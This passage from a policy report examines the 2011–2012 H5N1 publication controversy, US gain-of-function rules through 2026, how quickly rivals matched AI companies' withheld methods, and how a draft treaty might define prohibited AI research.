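No system existed for sharing the text only with people who qualified to see it, and there was still none when NSABB met again in March 2012. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified, check them, bind them to secrecy under the laws of many countries, and find out if any of them passed the text on. The board called the need for such a system critical and said many of the unsolved problems were legal.

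Gregory Breit's committee had managed something similar in 1940 by showing withheld fission papers to a limited number of researchers. But Breit dealt with a few American laboratories, while flu surveillance depends on laboratories and ministries all over the world, including in the countries where H5N1 was circulating. Limiting the information to a few readers would have left out people who needed it, and sharing it with all of them would probably have led to a leak. The board also worried that other countries would think the United States was hiding useful health information from them and become less willing to cooperate.

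### Why the board reversed itself

In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting on the two studies, where the authors clarified their results and participants discussed unpublished data. Both authors then revised their papers. On 29 and 30 March the NSABB reviewed the new versions in a closed session that included a classified briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after further clarifications.

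The majority concluded that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also concluded from new evidence from the field that knowing the specific mutations could improve surveillance. They still wanted Fouchier to leave out any additional information that would help someone make a virus with both properties.

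The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus did appear to have both properties, so his paper would be immediately useful to an attacker. They were less worried about Kawaoka's because he had worked with less virulent strains. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve differently from those in the laboratory and surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

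The dissenters had a good point about the benefits, since a list of warning signs is little use to officials who cannot check for them in time. But the eighteen experts disagreed mainly about a factual question, how dangerous the virus in the paper was, even after they had all read the paper, questioned its author and heard from security officials. Reviewers of an AI paper would often have to predict how well a method tested on small models would work on large ones, which is harder.

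The board supported unrestricted publication unless somebody could directly misuse the information to cause significant harm soon, or the possible harm was so great that no benefit could justify the risk. A paper on cheaper AI training would rarely meet the first condition. People who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction would rely on the second, which resembles Judge Warren's reasoning in the hydrogen bomb case.

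*Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, said the journal was "delighted" by the decision on Kawaoka's paper, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. *Nature* published the paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Nobody is publicly known to have misused either paper, but that is weak evidence that the risk was small.

### The Dutch export licence

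Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government to send his manuscript to an American journal. The American debate about his work had surprised Dutch officials, who saw the licence as the only legal tool they had, according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. European export rules cover applied research in the life sciences but exempt fundamental research, and the officials treated Fouchier's study as applied. This was apparently the first time a European government had required an export licence for a scientific paper.

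Fouchier refused to apply for an export licence. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) notes that he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He eventually applied under protest, and the minister for agriculture and foreign trade granted the licence on 27 April 2012 (CIDRAP, *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*, 2012).

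Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that scientists do not need a permit to publish, but in September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. According to DutchNews' *‘Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit’* (2013), the judges thought publishing without a permit would have broken European rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons. Under the ruling, similar flu studies in the Netherlands would also have needed permits.

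An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015. It held that the lower court should not have taken the case, because Fouchier had already applied for the licence and received it. No court has therefore settled whether the government was entitled to demand one. Fouchier avoided the risk of prosecution by applying, but his employer lost the chance to test the requirement in court.

An export rule like the Dutch one would probably cover much AI research. Work on better training methods usually has an obvious application, so an exemption for fundamental research would seldom apply.

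### From papers to experiments

The researchers were the first to restrict the experiments. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu scientists announced a 60-day pause in work that could make H5N1 more transmissible. They extended it to about a year while governments and funders worked out rules. The pause was voluntary, but few laboratories were equipped for the work, and scientists from the best-known ones had signed the announcement.

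In its March report, NSABB argued that officials should identify risky research early rather than when "a manuscript is ready for publication". The US government issued its first policy of this kind the same week. It required federal agencies to review research that used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins in any of seven listed types of experiment, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Administrators could apply the policy fairly easily by checking a proposal against the two lists, but the policy did not cover dangerous experiments on unlisted pathogens.

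Later measures concentrated on gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger properties.

| Date | Measure | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 to January 2013 | Pause in H5N1 transmission experiments | Researchers who volunteered |
| March 2012 | Review of seven types of experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins | Federal agencies and the researchers they funded |
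| October 2014 to December 2017 | Pause in funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Federally funded researchers |
| December 2017 | Funding resumes, with a health department panel reviewing the riskiest proposals | Researchers funded by that department |
| May 2024 | Longer lists of pathogens and experiments, due to apply from May 2025 | Federally funded researchers and their institutions |
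| May 2025 | Executive order suspending dangerous gain-of-function research | Federally funded researchers |
| July 2026 | Ban on federal funding for seven kinds of result | Federally funded researchers, with some duties for their institutions |

Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, notes that critics have long said these policies fail to restrict the most dangerous experiments. But COGR, an association of research universities, objected that the 2024 version would vastly expand the work needing review and place substantial new burdens on institutions.

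In May 2025, just as the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump suspended dangerous gain-of-function research by executive order and told officials to write a new policy. NIH then told researchers it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. It suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd main target for a rule meant to prevent pandemics.

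### The rules in 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, sets out the current rules. It replaces the list of pathogens with a test based on consequences. The government will not fund a study of any biological agent if the study seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. Both 2011 studies would almost certainly fall under the ban.

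A second category, potential dangerous research, can receive money after review. The two categories resemble the Banned and Controlled Research in MIRI's draft treaty, although here the reviewers must make sure that an approved study stays outside the prohibited category. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether a proposed study meets either definition.
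2. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five people at the institution assess the risks and plan changes to avoid a prohibited result.
3. A single national review body advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days.
4. The institution checks an approved project at least once a year. If the work may have become prohibited, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

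The review body can audit up to a quarter of the statements declaring a study harmless. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

Little of the policy concerns publication. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for sensitive manuscripts but does not require it. ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), adds that the government does not intend to impede publication of basic or applied research.

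Even some supporters of tighter rules dislike the policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly, according to 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported.

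Agencies were supposed to clarify the rules in detailed guidance. The policy sets the deadline for this at 120 days in one passage and 180 in another. In November 2026 Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed the flagged projects as paused and included no NIH guidance on the new policy. By then some researchers had been waiting about eighteen months.

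### Who pays for AI research

A government that reviews a study before funding it can act before there is a sensitive result to leak and before researchers have spent years on the work. If officials had reviewed the H5N1 studies for misuse at that stage, they could have asked for a different experiment, but by late 2011 the experiments were finished and officials could only argue about what the papers should include.

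Early review works less well when nobody can predict the result, as the NSA learned after approving the grant that helped produce the RSA cipher. An AI researcher can usually say that a project is meant to make training cheaper, but not whether it will cut the cost by 1% or 90%. The duty to stop and report covers some surprises, but only if researchers recognise them and interrupt their work.

This kind of review depends on who funds the research, which is the bigger difficulty for AI. NIH funding gave the United States influence even in Rotterdam, but private companies pay for much AI research, including most work on the leading models. A rule attached to federal grants would restrict university groups but not those companies, and it might encourage academics to move to industry.

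Biology has the same gap on a smaller scale. The 2026 policy requires institutions with federal life sciences grants to report risky work that other funders support, but it only encourages institutions without such grants to follow similar procedures. Its drafters acknowledge that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation. The ban also excludes purely computational work, including software for designing new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government will set up a group to monitor AI in biology but has not prohibited the use of AI in hazardous projects.

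A request for chips is the closest thing to a grant application inside an AI company. MIRI's draft treaty uses this by requiring approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP. But many of the innovations Barnett studied needed only a few chips, so researchers could make similar discoveries without requesting a large cluster.

Governments also have a reason to control pathogen experiments that does not apply to most small AI experiments. An altered virus can escape from a laboratory and start an outbreak even if the scientists publish nothing. A small test of an AI training method is usually harmless in itself. The danger comes later, if somebody uses the method to build a much more powerful system, so a government that banned the test would have to justify the ban by what other people might do with the knowledge.

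## What AI companies have withheld since 2019, and how fast rivals caught up

In 2019, AI companies still published most of their methods. By 2025, the leading American companies kept their best training methods secret, largely for commercial reasons, but rivals usually matched their results within months.

### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published a paper on the design and a small version of the model with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but held back the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May,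 one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

Meanwhile, OpenAI let four research groups study the larger versions under negotiated terms. Selective sharing was easier than with the bird flu papers because OpenAI needed to reach only a few universities. OpenAI also monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but no sign that anyone was seriously attempting it.

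Two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models, reproduced the full-size GPT-2 by August, about six months after OpenAI announced it. They adapted the code of a similar model called Grover and rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) values the computing at about $50,000. OpenAI had not published its rules for cleaning the data and did not answer the students' questions, but their model still performed about as well as the original on most test sets. They released it, arguing that many other people could also reproduce GPT-2.

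*Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes how Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained another copy of the model on a Google machine for about a week. He planned to release it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In *Addendum* he acknowledged that his copy matched the original in most technical details but performed significantly worse, which suggests that getting the same result took some skill or luck even with a published design.

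OpenAI withheld the finished GPT-2 model but had already described the idea behind it. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy could not stop motivated people from replicating the model. GPT-2 therefore provides little evidence about how long a training method would stay secret. Other developers had released larger models by November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

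### The debate over publication norms

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and campaign groups, was already discussing publication rules in 2019. In 2021 it issued voluntary recommendations that authors describe the possible harms of their work, that managers review risky projects early, and that conferences assess risk separately from scientific merit.

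In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) proposed that researchers choose how much to reveal. They could describe only an idea, or add an outline of the program, the training data, the trained model or a finished product. Each addition reduces the skill someone needs to misuse the work. The developers of Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, released only an outline of the code to protect online poker.

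Hagendorff also listed side effects of stricter controls. Compulsory registration could drive some research into secrecy, and scientists who had to assess their own work might play down its risks. He doubted that OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-2 was reliable, because it could detect few plans for misuse that were not public.

Hagendorff rejected the argument that someone else will do the research anyway. He replied that others only might do it, and that restraint can spread by example. The GPT-2 copies offer some evidence for both sides, because Leahy held back and the Brown group did not. But Hagendorff opposed restrictions on basic machine learning research, which has countless uses, and would limit only narrow applications such as fake video. He would leave alone general research of the kind that produces cheaper training methods, the main target of MIRI's treaty.

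MIRI had adopted a stricter policy in November 2018, when its director at the time, Nate Soares, announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would need a specific reason to publish a result. MIRI worried that its insights might help people build more capable AI, and it wanted researchers to be able to think without checking whether each idea was safe to share. In 2020 MIRI said that this research had largely failed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the secrecy contributed to the failure or kept anything dangerous from spreading.

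### From safety to competition

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of computation, the data and the training method. The company cited competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the time being.

OpenAI's choices about what to withhold fit his answer. It published GPT-2's design but restricted the model itself, which makes sense if the danger comes from users. It sold access to GPT-4 from the first day but kept the method secret, and that secrecy mainly hinders competitors. Whatever the company's motive, hiding a method can still improve safety by slowing down less careful developers.

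Google DeepMind became more secretive too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a six-month delay for strategically important papers on generative AI. One researcher could not imagine it publishing the transformer, which Google invented, under the new rules. Six months is about as long as a leading company can expect to stay ahead, so it loses little of its advantage by publishing after that.

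Commercial secrecy does not stop the owner of a method from using and improving it. A company also has no reason to hide a dangerous method that gives it no advantage.

### How DeepSeek matched o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. It also showed that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to work on each problem. It did not publish the algorithm, the practice problems or the scoring rules. It hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage.

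The Chinese company DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online 69 days later. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, it released the finished model, R1, for anyone to download, with a paper explaining the method. The core of it is fairly simple:

1. Start with a general language model and give it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.
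2. Have the model write a group of answers to each problem, and score each one.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each answer's score, and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary.
4. Adjust the model so that answers with positive results become more likely and those with negative results less likely, then repeat.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Earlier methods usually needed a second large model to estimate how good an answer should be. This method uses the group average instead.

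DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, in this way, without showing it any worked solutions. Its score on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. For R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand worked examples to make the reasoning more readable, then added more rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8%, about the same as o1.

DeepSeek could infer the general approach from OpenAI's announcement. Once rivals knew that reinforcement learning worked, and that it kept working with more computation, they knew where to spend their money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after one had shown it was possible. Several companies followed o1 within months, some with several times less training computation.

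The announcement did not reveal the details, and many outsiders guessed that o1 graded each step of its reasoning or searched through branching possibilities, as chess programs do. DeepSeek tried both ideas and reported that neither worked well at scale. It succeeded with GRPO, its own algorithm, which it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1. OpenAI has never published its method, so R1 shows that DeepSeek found a way to get similar results, but not whether OpenAI used the same one.

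Whether DeepSeek also copied OpenAI's outputs is disputed. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had evidence of copying, but it did not publish that evidence. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but said the web pages it had collected might include some. Copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect with a small model on a number puzzle for about $30. But the general model DeepSeek started from may have benefited from text written by OpenAI's models.

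Equal test scores can also exaggerate how far a rival has caught up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, though they think more recent Chinese models are good enough for much of it.

| What the developer withheld | Announced | First close match | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 model (design published) | February 2019 | Brown students, August 2019 | 6 months |
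| Full details of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes | November 2020 | Academic team, June 2021 | 7 months |
| GPT-4's model and method | March 2023 | Meta's Llama 3.1, the first comparable open model, July 2024 | 16 months |
| o1's model and method | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

These intervals are much shorter than the three to six years that GCHQ's ciphers stayed secret. Rivals took longest to match GPT-4, but that may have had more to do with its cost than with secrecy. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and more than a year later an interviewee told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and China, that no open model came close to it. Few organisations could then afford a training run of that size, even if they knew the method.

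### Other ways that methods spread

Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law forbids researchers to take documents, but they still remember which experiments failed. Epoch AI notes that some researchers have left OpenAI for companies with less computing power, such as France's Mistral, while others have moved in the other direction.

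Rivals can also train their own models on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words), and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Distillation works less well on small models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% on the AIME, while one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%.

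Distillation copies what a model can do without revealing how its developer trained it, so a company can keep a method secret and still lose most of the advantage. American companies borrow as well as Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

Theft is the hardest of these routes to measure because victims may not notice it or may keep quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of its technology from staff discussions. The public learned of this only in July 2024, from The New York Times. Finished models can also leak. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company first gave people online access, according to *The Gradient of Generative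 AI Release* (2023). Some intervals in the table may be too long because a thief could have had the method before anyone published a match.

### How far behind rivals were in 2026

Most estimates for 2026 put the best open or Chinese models four to nine months behind the best closed American ones. The open and Chinese groups overlap heavily, because the leading open models are Chinese.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. On the same index, it found that open models trailed closed ones by four months in early 2026, or by six if an open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more recent results for particular skills. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, runs its own tests and put DeepSeek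 V4 Pro eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the highest recent figure and links the lag to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

| Period or date | Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
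| January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, general index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | 8 months, or 2 on DeepSeek's own figures | CAISI |
| September 2026 | Open and closed models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
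| November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors | Up to 9 months | Ahmed |

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of science questions, close to the 96% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private programming test that developers could not practise for, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

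Reports disagree about how far Chinese models trail American ones. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that a new model from Moonshot had "all but erased" the American lead. A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, but a small percentage gap on an easy test can represent many months of work.

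### What a capability lag reveals about secret methods

A seven-month lag does not mean that a training method stays secret for seven months. Rivals may have distilled the leader's model, reached the same score by another method, or known the method all along but lacked the chips to use it. The leading companies also do not always release their best models, so their real lead may be longer than tests show.

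Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much of a language model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning came from computation, from progress shared by the whole field, and from the particular company. They studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. For the best models, computation explained 80 to 90% of performance. If that is right, a rival falls behind at the frontier mainly because it has fewer chips.

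Methods mattered far more for smaller models. Some companies used computation up to 61 times as efficiently as the small developers in the sample. Among major developers, the computation needed to reach one low score fell 50-fold in about two years, from roughly 1.3 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Company-specific methods and shared progress contributed about equally to the reduction. Under MIRI's draft treaty, this reduction would have moved a training run that reached that score from the monitored range to the unmonitored one.

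The company effect reflects better data, more skilled engineers and distillation from stronger models, as well as secrecy. Efficiency also varied within companies. After allowing for release date, the most efficient tenth of models were at least 41 times as efficient in their use of computation as the least efficient tenth. Companies evidently do not get the same result from a good recipe every time.

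A ban that capped computation would leave developers working with smaller models, where methods matter most. Keeping a method secret could then slow a rival more than it does today, when competition depends mainly on chips.

### Would secrets last longer under a ban?

All these intervals come from a race in which success brings customers and investment, and the main competitors have plenty of chips, though some have more than others. A worldwide ban would remove much of the commercial reward and much of the chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the draft treaty's limit, and its speculative guess for o1 is ten times more. The treaty would have prohibited training either model.

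A ban would also deprive followers of the leaders' help, because there would be no new model like o1 to show that an approach works, and no stronger model to distil. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a LessWrong post, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capabilities that Chinese companies develop themselves from those they derive from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. They argue that policymakers should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. The commentary *America First* concludes that a slowdown would probably hold back open models elsewhere too.

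Scher guessed that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. If the time to match o1 rose in proportion, it would go from 130 days to about 3.6 years at 10% effort and 36 years at 1%. But DeepSeek already had its algorithm when OpenAI announced o1, and a few people with the right idea might need no more time than before.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with little computing power catch up. It notes that keeping methods proprietary could slow them substantially, but that they still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops completely. A lasting ban would give them time to do so. They could also start from R1's published method and the open models people have already downloaded.

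## Where prohibited AI research would end and ordinary mathematics begin

A law against AI research would need a definition that thousands of researchers could apply to their work before starting it, whereas a company that keeps its methods secret only has to decide which of its own results to publish. The law could define prohibited research by its subject, the researcher's purpose, its effect on AI capability or the scale of the experiment. Research that meets one of these criteria often doesn't meet another. MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty uses all four.

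### Four possible definitions

A list of subjects is the easiest definition to apply, because an official could check a paper's topic against it in minutes. Article II of the draft has such a list, which includes data selection, ways to split training between chips, and optimizers (rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training).

But most work on these subjects makes little difference. Most changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested brought small gains, and common schedules for changing the step size during training performed about the same. A subject list would also cover a linguist who filters web text to study dialects, because such filtering is data selection, and it would miss useful ideas from subjects not on it. Scher and colleagues worry that a ban limited to machine learning would encourage researchers to develop other kinds of AI that technically fell outside it.

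A ban based on purpose would cover only work meant to produce more capable general AI, so it would spare a linguist with other aims. Investigators could look for evidence of purpose in grant applications, emails and pitches to investors. They would miss people who lied and people who found a better training method while working on something else, but they would catch a student who hoped to build superintelligence with an idea that could never work.

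A definition based on effect comes closest to describing what supporters of a ban fear. But it would miss methods whose effect nobody predicted, and Scher acknowledges that predicting the later effects of research is inherently difficult. It would also cover any general improvement in computing that also helped AI, such as a program that made all software run faster.

Even measuring an improvement is complicated, partly because its size depends on the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency advantage over the old LSTM design grows by about 63% a year as developers use more computation, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold. A rule against "significant" improvements would therefore have to specify the baseline. The gains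 from different changes also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured would give 21.7-fold, but combining the changes gave only 7.9-fold.

Scale is the easiest to verify, because inspectors can count chips. But Barnett's list of 36 innovations includes byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into pieces, and ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory needs over many chips. The original experiments on byte-pair encoding took about a thousandth of the 10²² FLOP at which the treaty's monitoring begins. Those on ZeRO used a negligible number of operations but needed the equivalent of about 50 H100 chips at once. A limit on FLOP would cover neither, and a limit of 16 chips would cover only ZeRO. Either limit could also cover a large medical or climate model that used only old methods, unless officials granted an exception.

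The draft's four tests can conflict. Suppose a weather scientist, using a few chips, finds a much cheaper way to train forecasting models, and it also works on language models. The purpose is innocent and the scale is small, but the subject is on the list and the effect could be large. Article VIII exempts applied research only if it does not advance general capabilities, so effect seems to matter more than purpose. But the scientist might not learn of the effect until someone else tried the method on language models.

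### Seven test cases

Under Article VIII, the treaty's Research Controls division decides whether Restricted Research is Controlled or Banned. The table gives the most likely reading of the November text for seven items. "Unclear" means the wording doesn't settle whether the work is Restricted at all.

| Item | Using or teaching what is already public | Developing something new |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Free | Usually free |
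| Reverse-mode differentiation | Free | Usually free, but unclear if it makes AI training much cheaper |
| An optimizer such as Muon | Free, but large training runs could use it only if it was on the approved list | Unclear; Controlled or Banned if the saving is "dramatic" |
| FlashAttention | Same as for Muon | Unclear |
| Faster matrix multiplication | Free | Free as a theorem, unclear as software, Controlled or Banned in an AI chip |
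| A generalisation bound | Free | Free |
| A university course on transformers | Probably free | Controlled or Banned if student projects count as Restricted Research |

**Gradient descent** finds a low point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. Lemaréchal (2012), in *Cauchy and the Gradient Method*, traces it to a note of 18 October 1847 by Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who wanted to calculate astronomical orbits. Cauchy subtracted from each unknown a small multiple of the function's slope in that direction. To minimise x² starting from x = 3, where the slope is 6, a step of 0.1 times the slope moves x to 2.4 and lowers the function from 9 to 5.76. AI developers use the same method to reduce a model's error, which is a function of billions of unknowns. The prohibition would not cover Cauchy's method or nearly all new theory about when it works.

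**Reverse-mode differentiation** calculates all those slopes together by working backwards through a computation. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, is a special case of it. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, explains that calculating the slopes takes only a small multiple of the work of the original computation, however many unknowns there are. Testing a billion parameters one at a time would take about a billion computations.

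Reverse-mode automatic differentiation, now used to train neural networks, was found by engineers in the 1960s while they were modelling chemical processes and electronic circuits. Seppo Linnainmaa developed it in 1970 to estimate rounding errors, and Griewank rediscovered it in 1987. Machine learning researchers reinvented it several times, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015). A ban based on purpose would have allowed Linnainmaa's work, and a ban based on a list of subjects would probably not have covered rounding errors. The method is unrestricted today, but an improved version could help weather forecasters and AI developers equally, and Article VIII has no clear rule for a result that serves both.

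Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced the optimizer Muon to even out each update, so that weak directions of change count about as much as strong ones. Its central step repeats a calculation that mathematicians had published by the early 1970s. With the usual settings, a direction of strength 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one round of the calculation and 0.99 after two. Muon beat the speed record for training a small GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35, and NVIDIA notes that developers later used it for the leading open models Kimi K2 and GLM-5.

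Article II lists optimizers, but Article VIII restricts a new one only if it significantly raises capability or "dramatically" cuts the computing resources needed. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, a 1.1-fold efficiency gain equals about a month of progress and a twofold gain nearly eight months. The draft gives no figure separating an ordinary gain from a dramatic one.

FlashAttention speeds up attention, the step in which a transformer compares pieces of text with each other. It gives the same result as the standard method but moves less data in and out of a chip's slower memory. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this saves time and energy without reducing the number of FLOP. Article VIII refers to "computational resources", so a new method of this kind is permitted if that phrase means FLOP, but Restricted if it means time on chips and the saving is large.

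If software raised a cluster used for hidden training from a quarter of its peak speed to half, the cluster could do twice as much training each week, although each run would still take the same number of FLOP.

**Faster matrix multiplication** would speed up AI training, which consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers called matrices. The standard method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices using eight multiplications, but Volker Strassen found in 1969 that seven are enough. Splitting large matrices into four blocks each lets his method save almost an eighth of the arithmetic. A training run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP that consisted almost entirely of matrix multiplication would shrink to about 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP and become legal.

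A new theorem about matrix multiplication would almost certainly be free of restrictions. Fast software based on it would help physicists and engineers as well as AI developers, and the draft does not make clear whether such software would count as a method for "training general-purpose AI systems". Article VIII restricts the design of more efficient AI chips, even if the gain is not dramatic, so a chip design that uses the algorithm could be Restricted even if the published algorithm is not.

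**A generalisation bound** limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data it learned from. Suppose a statistician tests 1,000 fixed rules on 10,000 independent examples and picks the best. A standard theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the chosen rule's error rate on new examples will be within 2.3 percentage points of the measured rate. The theorem describes learning but doesn't reduce the computation it requires, so it would not be restricted.

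Scaling laws are a harder case. They also describe a model's error mathematically, but developers use them to decide how large a model to train and on how much data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a better rule for balancing the two produced a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 levels of computation, which is more than a year of progress. A statistician could move from free to Restricted work without changing method or department.

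**A university course on transformers** teaches published designs. The draft forbids countries from sharing Banned Research by teaching it, and Article VIII has no cut-off date exempting older discoveries. Read literally, the ban could cover the transformer itself. The drafters probably don't intend this, since Scher's plan for reviewing training code would accept methods that were "previously known". Student projects are a bigger problem, because a student who invents a variation on attention for an assignment might be doing Restricted Research on a single chip, with a lecturer supervising.

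### Why nuclear information was easier to mark

Nuclear secrecy also had unclear boundaries, as KMS found with laser fusion, but much of the information concerned particular materials, quantities and designs. A classification guide can require a reviewer to withhold the mass of a component, which is the same fact whether a weapons designer or a student writes it down. Experts could also use established physics to judge a design without building it, as Livermore's reviewers did when they assessed the Nth Country bomb with computer programs.

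A training method is hard to judge from its equations, and even experiments on the optimizer Muon have given conflicting results. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The advantage of Muon and similar methods over AdamW, the usual choice, fell from 1.4-fold on the smallest models to 1.1-fold on the largest. A separate comparison, *Muon* (2025), found that Muon needed only 48 to 52% of AdamW's computation and that its advantage grew slightly with model size.

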